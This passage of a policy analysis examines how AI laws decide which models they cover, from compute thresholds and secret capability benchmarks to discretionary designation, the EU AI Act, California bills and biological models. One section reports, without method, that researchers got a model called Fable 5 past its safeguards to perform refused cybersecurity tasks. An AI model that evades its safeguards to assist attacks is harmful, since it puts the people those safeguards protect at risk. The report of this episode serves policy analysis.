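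The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. The developer could also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with them to choose those partners. The order provides that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

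On paper, designation brings no duties. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, still objected that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label. The newsletter writer hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds that a developer must engage with the government to learn whether its model is covered, and that the government also helps choose who gets early access. Those incentives could make the framework compulsory in practice. The newsletter also considers that the framework could become irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to use it.

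The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They reportedly finished in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, complained in Lawfare that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). More than four months after the order, a developer reading only public documents could not have told whether the framework covered its models.

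### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the Commerce order.

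Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the export controls were justified. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that they were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said other released models could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

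On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. When Trump signed the order, a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer considered the prediction correct.

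The episode is good evidence of what happens when officials have strong powers and no published criteria. It is much weaker evidence about the NSA's benchmark, because Commerce relied on export law and may never have used the benchmark. The episode also shows one advantage of discretion, since officials could respond within days to the Amazon researchers' discovery, which changed how dangerous Fable 5 appeared without changing its training compute.

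### A threshold only the regulator knows

Suppose the NSA has set its threshold at 60 points on a secret hacking test. On Kaplow's account, whether a law works as a rule depends on how much people can know about it in advance. Developers know almost nothing about this threshold, so it works as a standard for them, even though the NSA fixed it before any of them acted and can apply it as a rule.

The NSA gets most of a rule's administrative savings, because it can run the same test on each model and the result decides the case. Developers get none of a rule's guidance, because they don't know what is in the test. They also can't argue about how it applies, which leaves them worse off than under an ordinary standard, where they could study the regulator's earlier decisions and argue about what "serious risk" means.

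Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train a model to fail it. Tax authorities keep the formulas they use to pick returns for audit secret for a similar reason, and few people think this unfair, because taxpayers can still look up what they owe. A secret threshold is likewise defensible if crossing it only leads officials to examine the model more closely. If crossing it imposes duties or blocks a release, developers need to know where it is. The Atlantic Council similarly accepts that some technical details may stay classified but asks for public criteria wherever a company could face restrictions.

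Announcing which models are designated would help developers even if the test stayed secret. Suppose five released models score 30, 45, 55, 65 and 80 on a public hacking test, and the NSA announces that it has designated the top two. A developer whose model scores 40 can be fairly confident that it is exempt, and one whose model scores 75 can expect it to be designated, as long as the public test ranks models in much the same order as the secret one. The order doesn't require the NSA to announce its designations.

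Outsiders also can't confirm that a secret threshold was fixed beforehand. An agency could see that a model scored 58, move the line from 60 to 55, and say that it had applied its benchmark. The agency could rule this out by depositing a dated copy of the threshold with a congressional committee before testing each model. Without some such check, a secret rule gives developers no more protection from favouritism than a decision made after testing. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also raises the issue of combining a classified benchmark with a final decision by one official.

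### What discretion adds

The best argument for discretion is that lawmakers can't list dangers they haven't thought of. Executive Order 14409 gives up much of this advantage by assessing only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. The EU's criteria are much wider and let the Commission consider facts that emerge after release, such as how many people use a model and what tools they connect it to.

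*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes covering unfamiliar models as another way to reach unforeseen dangers. American chemicals law does something like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance missing from the list counts as new and needs the agency's clearance. An AI law could send unfamiliar models to a regulator and stop covering them once officials understood them. However, a chemical is either on the list or not, whereas every new AI model differs a little from the last, so someone would have to decide how different a model must be to count as unfamiliar.

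The value of a discretionary power depends on whether officials notice dangerous models and then act. In the invented country used earlier to compare thresholds, ten dangerous models fall below a line at 10^26 FLOP, and each miss costs 100 units. Suppose officials notice half of the ten and designate 60% of those they notice:

- dangerous models covered: 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3
- loss prevented: 3 × 100 = 300
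- cost of also designating 12 harmless models, under heavy duties: 12 × 5 = 60
- net gain: 240

If pressure from companies cut the share of dangerous models that regulators designate from 60% to 20%, and false alarms fell in proportion, regulators would cover one dangerous model and four harmless ones, for a net gain of 80. Antitrust officials mostly failed to notice mergers below the reporting threshold, while the Federal Reserve noticed Silicon Valley Bank's problems but didn't act forcefully enough. More testing staff would fix only the failure to notice problems.

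### Limiting the power

Critics of discretion worry that companies won't know in advance whether the rules apply to them, that decisions will be slow, unequal or swayed by outside pressure, and that officials will never use the power. Lawmakers can reduce all of these problems by requiring published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and appeals, although the EU and the United States have adopted only some of these safeguards.

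| Safeguard | EU designation | Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public criteria | Yes, but with no formula for combining them | No, the benchmark is classified |
| Written reasons | Yes, under general EU law | Not required |
| Deadline for a decision on a particular model | None in Article 52 | None |
| Way to challenge a decision | Reassessment after six months, or the EU's courts | No enforceable rights under the order |
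| Public list of covered models | Required | Not required |

Publishing the criteria for intervention does the most to give developers notice. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish which capabilities lead to a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much warning a company gets, and how it can appeal. With those criteria, a developer could have checked whether the Amazon researchers' findings met the threshold. But published criteria can still be useless if they are vague. Anthropic would have learned very little from a phrase like "severe cyber risk", whereas a named test with a pass mark might have settled whether the findings qualified.

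A slow decision leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, or keeps a useful product off the market if the model is harmless. Since the EU's Article 52 sets no time limit for a designation, a developer near the frontier could wait indefinitely to learn whether the Commission will cover its model. A fixed deadline would help, but lawmakers also have to specify what happens when the regulator misses it. If the model is then exempt, an overworked agency will let dangerous models through, but if the model is covered, the agency can impose duties by doing nothing. When the duties are light, coverage seems the better default because covering a model by mistake does little harm.

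Written reasons and appeals can help with pressure and unequal treatment. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who lets his own party use a new model before an election but shuts out the other, or who approves a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. It presents no evidence that either has happened, and allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But with secret criteria and no written reasons, nobody could tell an abuse from a sound decision. The government had also treated Anthropic inconsistently. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, while Commerce had an agreement with it to test its models before release.

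If Anthropic was right that other models had the same capability, the shutdown also treated similar models differently. A law could require officials to compare a model with similar ones already on the market and explain any difference in treatment. This requirement wouldn't always favour the developer, because officials might have a good reason to act first against the most widely used model, or might respond by acting against the others too.

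An article in War on the Rocks considers the objection that industry would capture an AI regulator, or that whoever holds power would politicise it. The article replies that without a structured institution, what happens to the public depends on companies' unverified claims, which is itself a form of capture. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks having no regulator is neutral, but it doesn't show that a new agency would resist pressure better. The article accepts that this depends on how lawmakers design the agency.

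One design separates the officials who assess a model from those who restrict it. Under the Atlantic Council proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would review models, and the Commerce Department's export office could impose restrictions only after a written finding from CAISI. A politician who wanted to punish a company would need the cooperation of both. But requiring two bodies to agree makes inaction more likely. If each would act on 80% of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, both would act on only 64%. CAISI is also short of money and has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council.

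According to the proposal, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a restriction, so the threshold for review shouldn't depend on what they volunteer. The EU avoids part of this problem because the AI Office can demand information and fine a company for misleading answers.

For emergencies, the Atlantic Council suggests that officials send congressional committees a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. Any emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. This expiry date mainly keeps officials from using an open-ended order as leverage in negotiations. It would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted only 19 days. An appeal might have, but only if a court or tribunal could decide within a week or two. Letting an order take effect immediately, with a quick appeal afterwards, avoids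 leaving a dangerous model available while the case is decided.

Most of these safeguards restrain a regulator from acting, so they don't address inaction. Lawmakers could require a regulator to decide how to respond to expert warnings within a fixed time, although it could still decide wrongly. For instance, if 31 members of the EU's scientific panel voted for an alert, the law could give the Commission 60 days to designate the model or publish its reasons for not doing so.

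### What American law requires of Congress

In the United States, a regulator's power to decide which models a law covers also depends on how Congress writes the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains three relevant doctrines. The Supreme Court changed the most practical of them in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means and give the agency's view weight only as far as it persuades them.

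A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. A federal energy law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term leaves some cases unclear. In 2010 the department defined the term to cover motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the department's definition, finding the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

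After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose whichever fitted the statute better. The department could argue that its power to set standards implies a power to define the term, but that argument is weaker than the one it won with. If Congress had instead written that the department "shall define small electric motor", the department could still choose the definition under *Loper Bright*, within the limits of the power Congress gave it. A court would have to check those limits and would presumably reject a definition that included the engine of a locomotive, but it would leave the choice between 1 and 3 horsepower to the department.

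Suppose a federal law covered models that perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, as the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 did. In 2028 the agency announces that 10^25 FLOP is now enough to match that performance, and a developer whose model used 2 × 10^25 sues. If the law expressly gives the agency power to set the figure, the agency only has to defend its choice as a lawful use of that power. Otherwise, it has to persuade a judge that its estimate of algorithmic progress is right, even though the evidence is compatible with a very wide range of estimates.

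The wording of the grant can also limit the agency. A power to update "compute thresholds" may not let it add a capability test when a new kind of model needs little compute, which is when discretion would be most useful. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), is a further obstacle because it requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the hypothetical example of an agency that runs a licensing system with a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover powerful models that need little compute. Even if Congress had broadly allowed the agency to update the technical conditions, a sceptical court might not find that clear enough for such a large extension.

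Congress could respond by granting a very broad power, but a grant with no guidance would conflict with the nondelegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. At present, a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. If the Court moved toward this view, a bare instruction to regulate "frontier models" would be vulnerable, particularly if the duties were heavy enough to affect the national economy.

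A statute could satisfy all three doctrines by stating a specific purpose and letting the agency consider a broad range of evidence. It might list the harms that concern Congress, expressly let the agency define covered models by compute, capability or any other relevant feature, and state that this power extends to models far below the current compute threshold. It should also name the duties that follow from coverage. A court could accept that Congress meant to let the agency require notification from a small model's developer, but doubt that Congress also meant to let it block the model's release.

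## Catching dangerous small and specialised models

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out small and specialised models. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) makes an argument with three premises:

- Smaller, specialised models may become at least as dangerous as the models the bill targeted.
- SB 1047 would have covered only the largest and most expensive models.
- Covering only those could give the public a false sense of security.

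Newsom concluded that California shouldn't settle for this bill. He wanted a law that considered where and how people use a system.

The claim about danger was a forecast, and for the worst harms it still is. In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author on a biological weapons report from the research organisation RAND, said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). A forecast can be a good enough reason to legislate, especially when nobody can recall a released model, but it leaves the number of dangerous small models very uncertain.

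The description of the bill was accurate, but only because legislators had dropped the performance test in the May 2024 text while answering complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. Dropping the test made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's objection, although the earlier text would still have missed most specialised models because it measured general performance.

Newsom's veto message gives no evidence that the bill would have made people complacent. Even if it would have, leaving out small models would justify a veto only if the false confidence did more harm than the bill's duties would prevent. Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. If some small models are dangerous as well as large ones, the obvious remedy is to add a second test for the small ones.

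Newsom's preferred criteria have a similar gap. He criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Those criteria suit a model that helps run a power station but not a protein-design model that a stranger downloads and runs on a rented computer, even though his argument was about small, specialised models of that kind. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

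A dangerous model can fall below a compute threshold because it is a specialised scientific model, a small general-purpose model that has caught up with older large ones, or an open model that someone has altered after its release. The triggers work differently in each case.

### Specialised scientific models

Some biological models can do many tasks, while others, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, do only one (GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). The often-cited example of a dangerous specialised model comes from chemistry, where a drug-discovery model proposed nerve-agent analogues, but most proposals for regulation concern biology.

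xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, is one of the largest biological models. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, so the usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the same figure. That is about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one.

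Most biological models are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute estimates exist for only a few of them, and range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could finish the smallest of these training runs in about four minutes. A compute threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover nearly everyone who does machine learning.

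Compute may be a poor guide to danger here. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. Small tools can also outperform large ones. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) cites a comparison in which specialised models predicted gene expression better than general-purpose DNA models, although fine-tuning might close the gap.

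A capability evaluation can catch a dangerous scientific model only if someone has built a test for its field. A written virology exam can't test a protein model, and checking the model's designs may take laboratory work. Developers have reported a risk-related evaluation for only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database. Of those models, 68% are leading language models and about nine are not. Experts whom Teran interviewed added that the field had focused on producing test scores without first deciding how much risk was acceptable, so a regulator couldn't use a score to make a decision.

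Laws on large models offer some protection against small ones. Biological tools generally take expertise to operate, which RAND describes as a barrier to misuse by non-experts. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on large language models can carry out initial interactions with these tools, which could lower the barrier. A law that covers the agent's developer can require safeguards against using the agent to operate such tools. But the protection weakens once an equally able agent is available as an open model.

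### Small general-purpose models

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (2024) has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about four times as much. Yet Microsoft reported that Phi-3-mini rivalled GPT-3.5, a much improved successor to GPT-3, on common tests. Part of the gain came from training on carefully filtered web pages and synthetic text. None of these models is especially dangerous, but a dangerous ability could spread to small models in the same way.

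Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap models will eventually perform nearly as well as the best. They imagine one developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a leader that starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8). A model's loss, its error in predicting text, depends on its effective compute C, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms:

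loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute reduces the first term but not the 1.7. At $1,000, both developers start with about 10^20 FLOP. The table applies the equation to later years. The last column shows how long ago the leader had a model as good as the one that $1,000 now buys.

| Year | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Cheap model's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
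| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss is largest after a little over three years, then shrinks because each further increase in compute improves the leader's model by less. But the delay keeps growing. On these assumptions, covering only the leader would give society almost five years to prepare for an ability that a $1,000 model reaches in year 10. After that, anyone with $1,000 could have the ability without meeting the trigger.

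The result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of text, that loss is a good measure of ability, and that better algorithms help both equally. The last assumption is doubtful, because other experiments by Gundlach, discussed earlier, suggest that much of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale. The paper also acknowledges that reinforcement learning and synthetic data may teach models skills beyond imitating human text, and that its conclusions may not hold for models trained this way.

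The paper's data are mixed. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use have quickly caught up with the best ones. But when Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, though they call that evidence inconclusive.

Models that are cheap to train can become dangerous even if they never catch up with the leading models, because a model that gains a harmful ability late can do much the same damage as one that gained it early. A capability evaluation with a fixed threshold can catch both, whereas the EU's bar for designation rises as the leading models improve.

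### Open models that someone alters

Researchers made Llama-molinst-protein-7b by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B, a general language model, on instructions about proteins. Meta trained LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, using about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the fine-tuning used 500 million tokens (an assumed figure), it took about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/2,000 as much.

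Such alterations are common in biology. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 build on an existing model, and 58 of those use the ESM-2 family of protein models. Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data as a safeguard, but Epoch AI points out that anyone with the model's weights can recover the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on that kind of data.

Counting the original training run, as the FRONTIER Act does, helps only if that run was near the threshold, and LLaMA-7B's was far below it. The EU's test for modified models wouldn't help either. It looks for changes that took over a third of the original compute, and the fine-tuning would have to be nearly 700 times larger to meet it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the one-third figure is only an indication of whether the change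 significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

A better approach is to consider likely modifications before the original developer releases the weights. The broad definition in Executive Order 14110 included models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well, even if the developer had added safeguards. Testers can check for this by fine-tuning a model before evaluating it. "Easily" is a standard, but a law could make it a rule by limiting the compute used for modification, for example to 1% of the original training compute. Without some limit, almost any capable open model would meet the definition.

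The regulator can do much less after release. It may not know who made the change, and designating the altered model won't remove copies from other people's computers.

The table shows how the three triggers treat each example if lawmakers add no special provision for biology. None of these models is necessarily dangerous.

| Example | Compute (FLOP) | Line at 10^25 or 10^26 | Capability evaluation | Discretion |
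| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (specialised) | 6 × 10^23 | Missed | Caught only by a test for its field | Caught only if the power covers specialised models |
| Phi-3-mini (small, general-purpose) | 7.5 × 10^22 | Missed | Caught if it passes a fixed mark | Possible, but hard if officials compare it with the frontier |
| Llama-molinst-protein-7b (altered) | About 4.2 × 10^22 | Missed | Caught if testers alter the original before release | Possible, but too late to recall copies |

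The entries in the last two columns also hold only if someone brings the model to the regulator's attention. Expecting this is optimistic when more than a thousand new biological models appeared in about a year and a half.

### Laws that require a model to be general

Lowering the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 wouldn't cover a purely specialised model, because both thresholds apply only to general models. Under Article 3(63) of the EU Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (*Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models*). SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A protein model that did only one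 job would meet neither definition, even if it were trained with 10^27 operations.

SB 1047 had no such requirement. Its final text applied to any "artificial intelligence model" above the compute and cost thresholds, so it would have covered a sufficiently large protein model. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for overlooking specialised models, but the law he signed is narrower on this point. The difference has little practical effect at present, since the largest biological training runs use around 10^24 FLOP.

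Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Commission experts looked at eight small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train (PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). An earlier draft had set the training threshold at 10^22 FLOP. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the draft also described benchmarks as "too immature" to classify models reliably.

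This 10^23 figure only helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, and is separate from the 10^25 figure for systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model above 10^23 may lack significant generality and that a model below it may still qualify as general-purpose. Clifford Chance (2025) gives the guidelines' example of a model that meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists weather forecasting and gaming as other narrow uses that the guidelines exclude.

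A DNA model would probably fall outside too, because the strings of letters it produces aren't language in the ordinary sense. However, under Recital 98 of the Act, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if it learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, seems to fit that description, and it does many biological tasks. Still, the examples in the guidelines suggest that the Commission wants breadth across subjects.

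Even a biological model that counted as general-purpose might be exempt under Article 2(6), which excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. To cover such models, lawmakers would have to change the Act's scope as well as its definition of a general-purpose model.

### The 10^23 line for biological models

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", without requiring them to be general-purpose. Epoch AI checked nearly a hundred biological sequence models against this threshold in early 2024. It identified one model above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which used six times the threshold amount. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

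The developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B were Chinese, so an American reporting rule had little power over them. The rule might soon have mattered more, because compute for these models had been growing 8-fold to 10-fold a year and several American models were close to the threshold. By February 2026 the largest biological runs had reached about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but the order was no longer in force.

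The evidence that models above the compute threshold were more dangerous is weak. Size is somewhat related to ability, since xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most tests, but those tests measured general skill with proteins. Leading protein language models also use about ten times as much compute as specialised protein models (Epoch AI), so the threshold was more likely to catch a broad model than a narrow one that might be better at a particular dangerous task.

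The threshold also exempted most of the people who build these models. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, and universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models. The exemption spared academic researchers needless paperwork, but the threshold would probably have missed a dangerous model from an ordinary university laboratory.

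The biological threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left another gap. Meta trained Galactica-120B with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases, but most of the data was text, so the threshold probably didn't apply. Epoch AI calculated that a model trained with 10^25 operations could use every known protein sequence and its training data would still be mostly non-biological.

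A developer could exploit this gap. Suppose it plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of protein data. Adding 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text would reduce the biological share to 48%. The training run would grow from 6 × 10^23 to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the general line of 10^26. At the prices assumed earlier, the extra computing would cost about $900,000. A law could prevent this by counting the amount of biological data instead of its share. That would also cover large chatbots trained on such data, but the general line may already cover many of them.

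### Triggers based on data or function

A trigger could be based on particular kinds of training data rather than compute. A developer knows what data it plans to use before training begins, so it can check whether the law applies. The definition of the data matters a great deal. Only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from viruses, so a trigger based on "biological sequences" would mostly cover data with no connection to pandemics.

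In Epoch AI's database, 159 of the 1,009 models with known training data used the Protein Data Bank, a general collection of protein structures, while 38 used GISAID, which holds influenza and coronavirus sequences. A narrower trigger that named GISAID would therefore cover less than 4% of these models, including very small ones. Many would probably be false alarms, because the people most likely to study these sequences are trying to prevent or treat disease. Officials would also have trouble checking, since developers share the training data for only 46% of the models in the whole database.

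The RAND strategy published in August 2026 would restrict access to some of the data. Guerra told Axios that tiered access could let legitimate scientists use the datasets most relevant to misuse while denying access to others. This could stop a small model from acquiring a dangerous ability. It would work best for data that nobody has published yet, because people already have copies of the rest. It could also slow research if approval took months.

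A trigger based on function asks what a model helps people do. The most developed example is the Global Risk Index, from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for close assessment. They scored each one on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up).

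If all 13 Red tools were dangerous and no others were, dangerous tools would make up 1.1% of the full list but 23% of the shortlist. In the earlier invented example comparing thresholds, light duties were worthwhile for a group if more than about 1% of its models were dangerous, and heavy duties if more than about 4.8% were. On those figures, light duties would be barely worthwhile for all 1,131 tools, while even heavy duties would be worthwhile for the shortlist. The 1.1% is only a rough guide, because the researchers didn't assess the other 1,074 tools as closely.

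A Red rating is an expert judgment of concern and doesn't show that anyone could cause a disaster with the tool. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the 13 tools in the highest-concern group, so at least eight, are open source. A law passed now would come too late to control access to many of them. The percentage doesn't show that openly available tools have more dangerous abilities, because availability is part of the score.

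Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't check how many Red tools would have crossed the 10^23 threshold, which would be the most direct test of whether compute tracked danger. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list could help people looking for a dangerous tool.

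RAND plans to give developers a calculator that estimates a tool's risk from its characteristics and how they intend to release it. Its use would be voluntary, and RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate. If a legislature fixed the questions and the score at which duties began, it would have a rule based on function that a three-person laboratory could apply in an afternoon. The laboratory could also understate the risk in its answers, so officials would need to check a sample.

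Both data and function triggers would fail if lawmakers kept the usual company-size conditions, such as $500 million in revenue, because a university research group wouldn't meet them. Such a group also can't afford a yearly audit, so duties that suit a large AI company could stop its research. Asking a biosecurity expert to review a model before its release would be more realistic. National laws also have limited reach, because the 57 shortlisted tools came from 24 countries.

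### Controlling the hazard at the point of use

Some people would avoid these problems by regulating the step at which a digital design becomes a physical danger. Someone with a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer still has to obtain the DNA, usually from a company that makes it to order. The company can check the order and the customer regardless of which model produced the design or how much compute it took. These checks can also stop people who used no AI.

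In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), which would replace a voluntary system with a requirement that DNA suppliers screen orders and verify who their customers are. Teran calls it the first serious bipartisan legislation to make screening compulsory.

Good screening reduces the value of a model trigger. In the invented example, missing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm. If screening would stop 90% of that harm, the figure falls to 10. Light duties are then worthwhile for a group of models only if more than 9% of them are dangerous, and heavy duties only if more than 33% are. At 23%, the shortlist in the Global Risk Index would still justify light duties but no longer heavy ones.

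The 90% figure would be too optimistic for the models that cause most concern. Screening usually compares an order with known dangerous sequences. Teran reports that analysts worry AI tools can design sequences that work like a listed one but don't resemble it closely enough to match. Drug officials had the same problem when chemists altered listed molecules. The analysts recommend screening sequences by function, but suppliers would then have to predict that function. A model that is good at producing unfamiliar designs is therefore dangerous partly because screening is less likely to catch them.

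An American law also can't make every foreign supplier check its orders, so RAND's strategy combines controls on materials, data and tools with better detection of misuse and stronger public health preparation. That seems sensible for biology, where an attacker has to get past several obstacles. Screening is already useful against known sequences, and a model trigger adds the most protection when a design is new.

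DNA screening doesn't address small models that are dangerous in other fields. Controls on chemical ingredients can play a similar role for some toxic substances, but someone with a small model that can take over a company's network needs only the model, a computer and an internet connection. The same is true of a campaign that floods the internet with synthetic content. Companies can improve their defences and police can pursue attackers, but there is no supplier who could prevent the harm by refusing an order. For these dangers, a trigger has to identify the model itself, preferably before its developer publishes the weights.

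## Combining triggers and keeping them current

A compute threshold misses a dangerous protein model that falls below it, and a biology test misses a language model that can break into company networks. Lawmakers who want to cover both need more than one condition in the trigger. Joining the conditions with "or" widens coverage, because a model has to meet only one of them, while "and" narrows it by requiring a model to meet them all.

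Suppose two tests each flag 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. A country has 20 dangerous models and 980 harmless ones.

| Trigger | Dangerous models covered | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either test alone | 14 | 6 | 98 |
| First test or second test | 18.2 | 1.8 | 186 |
| First test and second test | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

The "or" version is better for light duties, where a false alarm does little harm, and the "and" version may be better for heavy ones. Real tests tend to be wrong in some of the same cases, so combining them changes the results less than it does here.

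### SB 1047's successive definitions

The May 2024 text of California's SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations *or* with equivalent performance, to guard against misses. The final text required the compute figure *and* a cost above $100 million, to guard against false alarms. The performance condition was awkwardly worded because it depended on the performance someone would expect from a model's compute, so a distilled model that scored far better than its compute suggested might have escaped coverage.

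The sponsor of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the bill's performance condition with the cost condition on 5 June. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of regulation complained that the change weakened the bill's original intent and shortened its useful life.

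It is unclear whether the cost condition would have exempted any runs at first. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says it wouldn't have, because every run of that size cost more than $100 million. But Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using a rental price they call rather optimistic. At that price, the condition would have exempted some runs immediately.

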